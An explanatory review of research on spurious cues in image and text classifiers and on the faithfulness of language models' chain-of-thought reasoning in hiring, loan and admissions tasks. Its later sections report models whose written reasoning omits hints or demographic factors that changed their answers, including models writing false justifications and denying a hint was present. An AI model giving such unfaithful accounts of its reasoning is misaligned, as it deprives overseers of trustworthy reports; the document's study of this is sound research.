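Searches for misguided evidence usually find what somebody thought to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in the collection assembled by computer scientists but in none of the three curated by medical professionals. One of those three was the source of the positive Spanish images used by DeGrave and colleagues, whose model did badly on outside data. The two results are compatible, since DeGrave and colleagues took their negative images from another collection and the 2023 paper tested for only two cues. But a hospital that had read only that the paper found no differences in the collection might have trusted its images too much. The 1990s project similarly noticed the pattern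 involving asthma but missed one involving chest pain.

We also can't tell from these studies how common shortcuts are, because researchers choose models they already distrust, and a search that finds nothing is less likely to be published. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* reviews 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024, but that number reflects how much researchers have written about the problem. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to sample models regardless of whether they suspected a shortcut, and search each one in the same way.

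The studies also can't show that a shortcut harmed anyone. Researchers trained the X-ray, COVID-19, race and knee models for their own experiments, and the pneumonia networks of the 1990s never reached a clinical trial. DeGrave and colleagues copied the methods of published COVID-19 systems but didn't test those systems. Finding harm would require the records of patients whose doctors had acted on a model's output.

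## Experiments that plant a false cue and try to find and remove it

Nobody has a full list of the false cues that the models in the last section relied on, so nobody can say what share of them the searches found. Researchers avoid this problem by putting a false cue into the training data themselves. They then know what the model has learned, and can check whether a tool finds the cue and whether a repair removes it.

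Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained a network to sort X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone growth. Before training, they added a hospital's tag, "MGH", to the images from children who had not reached puberty. The network could then use the tag to identify those images, even though the tag has nothing to do with bone age.

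To confirm that the network had learned the tag, they took untagged images that it had placed in some other stage, added the tag, and counted how often the answer changed:

spurious score = P(the model answers "before puberty" with the tag added, given that it answered otherwise without it).

The researchers treated a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85, and compared the faulty models with sound ones that scored below 0.1 for every cue in the study. The other cues were a striped pattern and a blurred background. The researchers also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

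### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

An explanation can't reveal what a model has learned if it would look the same for a model that had learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several heatmap methods for this fault. They replaced a trained image classifier's internal numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap explaining its decisions should change. The heatmaps from two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change.

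In another test they shuffled the labels of the training images. The resulting networks memorised over 95% of the false labels and did no better than chance on new images. Heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Two other methods, the plain gradient and GradCAM, passed both tests. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising the network scrambled which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the bird in the photograph was still visible in the map.

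The heatmaps that failed looked much like the output of edge-detection software, which uses neither a model nor training data. A doctor who saw the outline of a bone light up might conclude that the network was relying on the bone, when the outline would have lit up anyway. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) similarly reports that, in some settings, the heatmaps for images unlike anything in a network's training data looked like those from a network trained on such images. A model's owner can also make explanations misleading on purpose. Adebayo and colleagues note that two earlier teams had shown how to manipulate heatmaps.

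### Suspected and unsuspected cues

The 2022 experiments by Adebayo and colleagues compared a person who suspects the tag, and so examines explanations for tagged images, with one who has never thought of it and examines only untagged images. They tested three types of explanation: heatmaps, concept activation, and lists of the training images that most influenced a decision. In concept activation, the user supplies examples of something, such as images with a tag, and the software measures how strongly the model's score responds to it.

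When the user suspected the cue, heatmaps and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blurred background. None of the explanations reliably distinguished a faulty model from a sound one when the user didn't suspect the cue. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for models that did not use it.

The comparison is harsh in that someone who has never thought of tags will still come across tagged images if they are common, as researchers did with the horse photographs. A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, came closer to ordinary use. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. The researchers warned only some of them about possible false cues. No type of explanation helped unwarned participants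 detect that the model was relying on a false cue. Among those who were warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible cues. Specialists working in their own field, such as radiologists judging X-rays, may do better than these participants.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, proposing a different way to score explanations when the cue is unknown and concluding that some explanations may be effective. It also notes that researchers have no agreed method for comparing explanations, so part of the disagreement may be about measurement. But the participants in the 2022 user study had to notice that something was wrong, as hospital staff would need to, rather than interpret a score computed from many explanations.

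### Software that proposes the cues

If people can only confirm cues they already suspect, software might suggest cues for them to check. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system that does this for text classifiers. They tested it on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, without planting any cues. Earlier research had established which cues these models pick up from a standard dataset, so they could roughly check the system's results against known cues.

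Each item in that dataset is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers' habits left patterns in the data. For example, second sentences that contradict the first contain more words like "never" and "not". UNMASK searches for such patterns in four steps:

1. A large language model reads examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
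2. The software runs the code on labelled examples and keeps the patterns that go with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another part.
3. It looks at examples where a pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. A model that relies on the pattern will still tend to give that label.
4. A language model rewrites examples as little as possible, so that the pattern disappears but the correct answer stays the same, and another language model checks the rewriting. If the tested model's probability for the usual label falls by enough, UNMASK counts the pattern as a cue the model uses.

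The language model proposed 625 patterns for the sentence pairs, and the system selected ten. Rewriting the sentences confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect came from pairs that share more than two words, where removing the overlap lowered the probability of "implies" by about 15 percentage points. Removing negative words lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about eight points.

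The pattern most strongly associated with a label, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, failed the rewriting test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this result is doubtful evidence for it, because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, nearly as much as removing negative words, which passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples. Three patterns that BERT uses and RoBERTa doesn't are better evidence, because their effect on RoBERTa was below three points in every run.

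UNMASK cannot distinguish bad cues from legitimate ones. In film reviews, it found words such as "superb" that predict the label, but rewording the reviews without changing their sentiment barely affected BERT's predictions, and the system reported no cues. The researchers had expected this, since such words are part of what makes a review positive. In online comments, however, UNMASK listed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" as a spurious cue, although an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Removing this cue had the largest effect on toxicity judgements, lowering BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points, though that figure overstates the effect of the insults alone because the edits often removed several patterns together.

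The system also misses anything nobody can express as a line of code, such as a bias about topic or style. It needs a model to test, too. Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the data-screening steps on a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found associations with length, formatting and apologetic refusals. A model could learn these patterns from the collection, but without tests that rewrite the text, nobody knows whether any model did.

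### Switching off internal features

Other researchers look for the cue inside the model. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild each list from a longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope each feature will stand for something they can name, such as gender or a profession.

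A standard test plants a link between the two. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes a version that uses short biographies in which the professors are men and the nurses are women. A simple classifier trained on them to recognise the profession also learns to use gender. The researchers switch off the features most closely associated with gender and measure how well the classifier then recognises professions:

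score = (A_after − A_before) / (A_best − A_before),

where A_before and A_after are its accuracy before and after the change, and A_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the best possible is 90%, the score is 15/30, or one half.

Scores are improving on small models. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports results that match or beat ordinary autoencoder training. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports better scores at every setting on a model with 160 million parameters. On a model with two billion, its method scored slightly lower when about 110 or fewer features were active at once, and higher when more were. But in this test the researchers tell the software to look for gender. High scores show that it can separate a suspected cue from the rest of the model, which is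 useful for repair, but they don't show that it would reveal a cue nobody suspected.

Lee and colleagues describe a case where researchers strengthened a language model's features connected with regular expressions, a notation for searching text, and the model got better at problems that needed regular expressions. They also report that a feature found using text from chats, which seemed to represent refusing a request, did not carry over to ordinary web text. They warn that a feature linking gender and profession could fail in the same way.

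*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method meant to work without anyone naming the false cue in advance. The method examines how further training on a new task has changed a model's internal numbers and picks out the directions of greatest change. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, this recovers the direction of the false cue, but the proof gives no guarantee when the link between the cue and the task occurs naturally. Someone who knows the subject also still has to inspect the directions and judge which are spurious.

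### How the repairs work

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can favour a model that sacrifices a small group. The hospital with the scanner mark had 1,000 images in four groups. With error rates standing in for losses, the two models from that example compare as follows:

| Group | Images | Errors of the model that uses the mark | Errors of the model that uses the lungs |
|---|---|---|---|
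| Pneumonia, mark | 475 | 0% | 10% |
| Pneumonia, no mark | 25 | 100% | 10% |
| Healthy, mark | 25 | 100% | 10% |
| Healthy, no mark | 475 | 0% | 10% |
| Average over all images | | 5% | 10% |
| Worst group | | 100% | 10% |

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or Group DRO, minimises the largest expected loss over the groups. If L_g is the expected loss in group g, and n_g of the n images belong to it, then

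- ordinary training minimises the sum of (n_g/n) · L_g over all groups, and
- Group DRO minimises the largest L_g.

Ordinary training favours using the mark because that gives an average error of 5%, against 10% for using the lungs. Group DRO favours the lungs because it compares the error in the worst group, which is 10% for the lungs and 100% for the mark. In practice, Group DRO trains on every group but counts those where the loss has been high more heavily. Delzer and Bender point out that a large network can memorise the 50 exceptional images, so its training loss is low in every group even though it still uses the mark for the other images. Users try to prevent this by penalising large weights and stopping the training early.

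*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) assumes that the network has learned to recognise both diseased lungs and the mark, but that its last layer gives the mark too much weight. It retrains only that layer, using the same number of images from each group, so the size of the smallest group limits how many images can be used. The hospital could use 25 from each group, or 100 in all, preferably ones the network has not already trained on.

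Two further methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, act on the cue's direction in the network's internal activity. Take healthy patients only, and subtract the network's average activity for images without the mark from its average for images with it. The difference, v, is the direction of the mark. (Mixing sick and healthy patients would mix the disease into v.) P-ClArC replaces the part of every image's activity that lies along v with the average for unmarked images. RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty:

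total loss = ordinary loss + λ · (s · v)²,

where s says how the network's output responds to small changes in its activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the output doesn't respond to changes along v, the penalty is zero. Both methods work well only if the mark and the disease have separate directions. If they overlap, suppressing one damages the other.

*Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (CFKD) creates examples that the training data lacks. An image generator makes a small change to each image so that the network's answer flips, and a teacher who knows the subject checks the result. If the answer changes from healthy to pneumonia because a mark has appeared, the teacher says that the lungs are still healthy, and the altered image is added to the training set with the label "healthy". After many such additions, the mark no longer predicts the disease.

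### The 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender tested all five repairs under conditions they consider typical of medicine, with few images and a strong false cue. They used five collections of images:

- **Squares**: the network must judge the brightness of a small square, and the false cue is the brightness of the background.
- **Smiling**: photographs of celebrities, with a watermark that is bolder on most of the smiling faces.
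- **Blond**: the same celebrities sorted by hair colour, with gender as the false cue.
- **Camelyon17**: breast cancer spread in tissue samples, with a colour cast that differs between two hospitals.
- **Follicles**: the stage of development of ovarian follicles, with their size as the false cue.

They made two versions of each of the first four collections, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the correct class in 98% of images. The images in which it matched the wrong class formed two minority groups, each with eight images for training and two for *validation* (comparing different settings before the final test). In the asymmetric version, only one group was this rare. The follicle collection was too small to divide this way, so they used its 1,507 images unchanged, with a false cue that had arisen naturally.

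The networks looked accurate before repair. The one trained on the symmetric Camelyon17 images was 99% accurate in validation, but only 9.2% accurate on its worst group in a test with equal numbers of images from each group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The researchers gave the true groups to each method that needed them.

| Images | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
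|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
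| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |

Most repairs raised worst-group accuracy, but three lowered it. Many of the repaired networks still did worse in their worst group than a coin toss, which would be right about half the time. CFKD had the highest average worst-group accuracy over the nine sets, at about 63%, followed by RR-ClArC at 61%, Group DRO and P-ClArC at 48% and DFR at 36%. Delzer and Bender rank the methods mainly by average accuracy across the four groups. On that measure, CFKD came first on six of the nine sets.

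CFKD's lead needs some qualification, partly because Bender helped to invent the method. The study also replaced the human teacher with a second network trained on data in which all groups were the same size, so CFKD benefited from unbiased data that the other methods didn't have. A human teacher would have had to judge four altered images for each original, or 4,000 for a set of 1,000. CFKD failed on the asymmetric Camelyon17 images, and the researchers couldn't work out why, because judging whether an altered sample is realistic takes expert knowledge of tissue.

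DFR, however, was at a disadvantage because the researchers gave every method the same data and kept back no extra images for it. For most sets it retrained on 32 images that the network had already memorised, which left almost no error to correct. It did far better on the follicles, where it had 93 images from each group. Group DRO normally guides training from the beginning, but here it started from a network that already relied on the cue. Both methods had done well in earlier studies with hundreds of minority examples, so the ranking applies to scarce data. Differences of a few points mean little because the researchers trained only one network per set.

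The results differ when data is plentiful. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns from UNMASK to define the groups for DFR on a set of about 269,000 online comments. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that an earlier study had reached with groups labelled by hand, while its overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. DFR did not help with the sentence pairs. A different repair worked best there, raising BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on a test designed to defeat the word-overlap cue. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons have sometimes found ordinary training as good as the leading repairs.

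### Labelling the groups without an answer key

Every repair in the table except CFKD requires labels showing which images contain the cue. Hospitals seldom have these labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from *SpRAy*, the method that had earlier uncovered the blue borders around aeroplanes. SpRAy groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person then looks at the images in each cluster and decides which cue the network was using.

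This worked almost perfectly for the squares, where the false cue was simple. It worked badly for the symmetric version of the smiling faces. SpRAy put 30 images into a minority group that should have had ten, and only six of the 30 belonged there. For hair colour, the researchers never got usable labels because the images clustered by background colour instead of gender. Some tissue images had a black bar across them, and these stood out more than the images the researchers were trying to find. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have got the same results.

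Poor labels could undo the benefit of a repair method. On the asymmetric Camelyon17 images, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true labels but 38.6% with SpRAy's, which is lower than with no repair. On the symmetric smiling faces, switching from true labels to SpRAy's lowered RR-ClArC's accuracy from 32.6% to 12.6% but raised Group DRO's from 4.8% to 40.8%. More accurate labels should not hurt a method this much, and the researchers attribute the Group DRO result to how they had to choose settings.

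### Choosing settings with two images

Each repair has settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the layer to change, and developers choose them by comparing accuracy on the validation images. If those images contain the same false cue as the training data, settings that leave the cue in place score better on overall accuracy. Averaging the accuracy of each group avoids this in principle, but here most of the minority groups had only two validation images.

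Suppose a developer tests networks on only two images from a minority group, and each setting produces a network that classifies half of that group correctly. Each network has a one in four chance of getting both images right and looking perfect. If the developer tries 20 settings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one network looks perfect is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. Because all the networks are tested on the same two images, their results are not independent and the true chance is lower, but it still grows with the number of settings.

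Delzer and Bender saw the effect repeatedly. For the asymmetric hair-colour images, P-ClArC did best in the final test when it acted on the sixth layer, but did best on the validation images when it acted on the first. For the follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing RR-ClArC's settings by validation worked about as well as picking them at random. Group DRO's results were steadier, perhaps because it had only one main setting to tune.

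A hospital could collect more validation images, but if each minority group makes up 1% of its patients, it needs about 10,000 images to get 100 from each group. Deliberately picking out the exceptions would take less work, but someone would have to know what pattern they are exceptions to.

Nearly all these repairs also depend on someone recognizing the false cue. Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation image, while DFR and the two direction methods need labels for a sample. CFKD needs no labels, but it needs a teacher who can tell when a change to the image should not have changed the answer. A hospital that doesn't know about the scanner mark can't label images by it, and the 1990s pneumonia project could have repaired its networks for asthma but not for chest pain, because nobody had noticed that problem. If the mark had matched the diagnosis in all 1,000 images,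 the hospital would have no exceptions for Group DRO or DFR to use even after someone noticed the mark, though CFKD could still generate some.

### Planted and natural cues

A tool that misses a hospital tag in plain sight is unlikely to find anything subtler, so a failure in these experiments is fairly good evidence that the tool would miss natural cues too. A success is weaker evidence that it would find them. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warned that results from such tests might not hold in real conditions, and a planted cue is usually simple, confined to one part of the image and almost perfectly tied to the label. The natural cues in the last section often had none of these properties. Most regions of a chest X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, and researchers couldn't locate the information about race at all.

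Delzer and Bender's results suggest that tests with simple cues may exaggerate how badly a shortcut harms a model and how easy it is to find and remove. Before repair, their networks relied almost completely on the simple cues, with worst-group accuracy between 1% and 12% for the squares and the watermarks. Gender, which a network has to infer from many details of a face, did less harm, leaving worst-group accuracy at about 40%. But SpRAy failed to find it, and most of the repairs made little difference to the symmetric version. Even a small change in the cue can matter. SpRAy had found the source tag on the horse photographs, which was either present or absent, but struggled with a watermark that appeared on every face and varied only in boldness.

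A dataset with a planted cue can also contain cues that nobody planted. The researchers found the black bars and the background colours by accident, and couldn't measure how much the networks relied on them because nobody had labelled the images that contained them. The final tests balanced the groups only for the planted cue, so a repaired network could have switched from the watermark to another pattern shared by the training and test images and still scored higher.

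In experiments on natural cues, researchers have no planted cue to check their findings against. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang and Anzaku, 2025) studied networks that process an image as a set of small patches. The researchers removed one patch at a time and measured how much the network's answer depended on patches outside the object. Networks with the same design relied on such patches to very different degrees, depending on how they had been trained. Delzer and Bender used a single design and trained every network in the same way, so a hospital can't assume that its own model would respond to a repair as theirs did.

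## Tests of the reasons language models give

Almost every tool in the last section required someone to suspect the false cue already. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, seem to avoid this problem because they can write out their reasons in ordinary words. Many write a *chain of thought*, or reasoning text, before they answer. If a bank's model refused a loan because of the applicant's religion, and its chain of thought mentioned religion, a reviewer could spot the problem without having suspected it. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call such text a unique opportunity to catch AI systems that are about to misbehave, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

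The text helps only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer. Nobody can judge that by reading a single text, because a plausible false reason looks just like a true one. Researchers use paired inputs instead:

1. Write two versions of a case that differ in one fact, such as the applicant's religion.
2. Give both to the model and see whether the decision changes.
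3. If it does, check whether the chain of thought cites that fact as a reason.

An auditor who erases the scanner mark from an X-ray and resubmits it carries out the first two steps. The third step requires a model that writes. A model has an *unverbalized bias* if a factor shifts its decisions but its chain of thought doesn't cite that factor. "Bias" here doesn't imply that the shift is unfair.

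### Hints that changed the answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave the classic demonstration in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they gave models a question with added text that suggested a particular answer. The text shifted the models' answers significantly, but their reasoning never mentioned it.

Those models reasoned in writing because the prompt told them to. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write a chain of thought without being told to. In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasoning models test questions with hints about the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the times it used it, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another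 experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* adds that some reasoning models wrote that they could see no hint in a question, but still gave the answer the hint pointed to.

A reviewer who relied on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's text would have missed the hint about three times in four. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports, however, that this rate depends on how a cue reaches the model.

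The model's internal numbers may be better evidence of its reasons than the text it writes. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin tested *probes*, simple classifiers that read those numbers. Before the model had written a word, the probes predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought. After the model had finished writing, the probes were more accurate than the second model. But the researchers had planted the hints and knew what the probes should detect.

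### Résumés that differ in a name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on a task closer to ordinary use than questions that come with a hint about the right answer. They asked the models to decide which job candidates to interview, and changed the names on the résumés to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

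With short prompts, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. For the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reached 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Cutting the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

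Asking the commercial models to reason in writing removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, because the newer model rejected almost everyone.) Writing out reasons can therefore change a model's decisions, but that doesn't guarantee that the reasons explain them.

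Karvonen and Marks searched the justifications using keywords and GPT-4o and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning on, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. The decision flipped for 63 résumés, and again no chain of thought acknowledged either factor. If the model had cited race or gender in one such case in 20, the chance of finding none in 63 would have been about 4%.

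### Editing the model instead of instructing it

Because instructions had failed, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal activity. The method resembles P-ClArC, the image repair from the last section that suppresses a cue's direction inside a network. For race, it works like this at each layer:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in the person's race, and average its internal activity for each group.
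2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each entry by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and call the midpoint b.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, replace its activity v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

The term v · u is the current activity's position along the race direction, and the formula moves it to b. If one group averages 1 along u and the other averages 3, then b is 2. Résumés at 2.8 and 1.1 both move to 2, so the model can no longer tell them apart along that direction. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender. Setting the position to zero instead had left some models unable to give a valid answer.

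They applied the edits to four models whose internal numbers are public. In the realistic settings, where gaps had reached 11 points, the edits usually brought them below 1 point and always below 2.5. The directions came from artificial examples but worked on real résumés. The edits also worked when the only sign of race was membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, where deleting names would not have been enough.

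The edits somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 79.9% to 79.8% for Mistral Small 24B, from 75.7% to 75.2% for Gemma-2 27B, from 77.3% to 76.2% for Gemma-3 27B and from 73.2% to 69.5% for Gemma-3 12B. Where a model had shown no bias before the edits, they changed its average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

An employer that rents a commercial model cannot make these edits, because it has no access to the model's internal activity. Someone also has to choose which factor to remove. Karvonen and Marks removed race and gender because people already worry about them, and they tested only the categories Black, White, male and female. The edits also don't make the reasoning text a more honest account of the decision.

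### A search for factors nobody had named

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search. Like UNMASK, which looks for cues in text classifiers, their system has a language model propose the candidates. It then tests them on paired inputs:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes factors that might sway a decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
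2. Another language model rewrites each application in two versions, one with more of the factor and one with less. A third drops any factor whose rewriting changes something else that matters.
3. The tested model decides on the original applications. If it cites a factor in more than 30% of its answers, the system drops that factor, since the model is already open about it.
4. The model then decides on the pairs, starting with 200 and doubling the number at each stage. Where the decision flips, a language model checks whether either text cites the factor as a reason. The system drops the factor if more than 30% of the flipped pairs do.
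5. A statistical test decides whether the flips lean one way by more than chance would explain. Clear cases stop early, as do hopeless ones.

Dismissing a factor counts as citing it, so "religion is not relevant here" would be a citation. Merely repeating a factor from the application is not meant to count.

The researchers tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). Each decided whether to interview job candidates (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students (1,500 applications).

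### Counting the flips

The statistical step is *McNemar's test*, a standard test for paired yes/no results. Suppose, with invented counts, that a model sees 2,500 loan applications twice, once with a sentence that gives the applicant a minority religion and once with one that gives a majority religion. It makes the same decision both times for 2,148 of them. For 222 it approves only the minority version, and for 130 only the majority version. Applicants with the minority religion therefore gain

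(222 − 130) / 2,500 = 3.7 percentage points.

If religion made no difference, each of the 352 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like tosses of a coin. The test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

(222 − 130)² / (222 + 130) = 92² / 352 ≈ 24.

The 2,148 unchanged decisions do not affect the statistic. The statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant in a single test at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of 24 or more about once in a million tries.

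A search that tests many factors needs a stricter standard, because about five out of 100 factors with no effect would pass at the 5% level. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide 5% by the number of factors they test. With 100 factors, the statistic would have to exceed about 12, and the invented result is well above that.

### What the search found

The invented counts are based on a real result. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when one added sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by his creditworthiness in the other. Only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed cited religion.

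Across the seven models and three tasks, the system reported 52 unverbalized biases. They ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 points, with an average of 3.4. Some of the larger ones were:

| Task | Model | Version the model favoured | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Female candidate | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Black candidate | 5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent in Spanish | 4.0 |
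| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Flawless English | 4.8 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal tone | 4.4 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Female applicant | 6.0 |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Name suggesting a minority | 5.8 |

Some of the 52 overlap, because the system often tested one factor in several ways. In hiring, for example, six factors were versions of gender. Every gender effect favoured women and every racial effect favoured minorities, in line with Karvonen and Marks. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained the models to avoid discrimination, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

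Earlier manual work had not covered Spanish, English or tone. To see whether Spanish mattered as a skill, the researchers tested other languages on four models, with 200 pairs each. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had little effect. This suggests the models were responding to ethnicity rather than language skills, but none of these smaller tests met the strict standard.

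One pair of applications shows why a reviewer would struggle to notice any of this. Claude Sonnet 4 read an application from a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, the model wrote that the income was too high for a janitor and might indicate fraud, and it rejected him. When the application called him African American, the model praised the same income and approved the loan. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, and a loan officer who saw only the first might have found the warning useful.

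### Factors the models did cite

The system was looking for silence, so it discarded the cases in which the models were open about their reasons, and there were many of these. For QwQ-32B's loan decisions it started with 152 factors. It dropped 53 because the model routinely cited them and 71 because the model cited them when its decision flipped. Another 25 had no significant effect, which left three. (Elsewhere the paper says that 96 of 99 significant effects dropped out because the model cited them, but by its own breakdown 25 of those 96 were not significant.)

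The chain of thought included several of the strongest influences on these decisions, and some had far larger effects than the factors it left out. Living near the job raised a candidate's chance of an interview by 20 points, and signs of a willingness to learn raised it by 18. Both factors appeared in the chain of thought every time the decision flipped. Good English raised the chance by 21.5 points and was cited in 79% of cases, although it had been absent from the models' reasoning about loans. Whether a factor was cited therefore depended partly on the task.

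Grok 4.1 Fast had only three unverbalized biases, and none in admissions. Of the 30 factors that the system reported for other models, 17 had no significant effect on Grok's decisions, and another 10 did not count as unverbalized because Grok mentioned them. Grok discussed one racial factor in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions decisions, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It cited diversity in an applicant's favour in admissions, but in loan decisions it sometimes noted a person's background and called it irrelevant. A model can therefore have few unverbalized biases and still use race openly.

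Training a model to reason did not clearly make it better at reporting what influenced its answers. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a model built on the same base but without the reasoning training, and found three unverbalized biases in each. In an earlier study by Chua and Evans, however, reasoning models cited artificial cues 59% of the time and other models 7%. An artificial cue, such as a line in the prompt that says which answer a professor prefers, may be easier for a model to report than a tendency it picked up in training.

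### What the numbers can bear

The language model that checked for citations agreed with two of the researchers on 84 of 100 texts. Most of its errors were finding citations that people didn't see, which would make the system miss biases rather than report false ones. The researchers also gave Gemma 3 27B instructions to favour certain applicants, either openly or in secret. The system found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly discarded all 40 open ones. The secret biases were stronger than natural ones, since the instructions told the model always to approve one version and reject the other.

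A low citation rate is weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than it looks. Models generate text partly at random, so the same application can get different answers on two runs. In the invented example, suppose that the 130 flips towards the majority religion were chance, and that as many chance flips went the other way. Religion would then have decided only 92 of the 352. A model that cited religion exactly when it affected the decision would cite it in 26% of the flipped pairs, and the system would still report an unverbalized bias. Chance flips can't explain every result, because some factors had citation rates of only 1% or 2%. But a flip doesn't prove that religion decided one person's case. Running each unchanged application twice would show how many flips to expect by chance.

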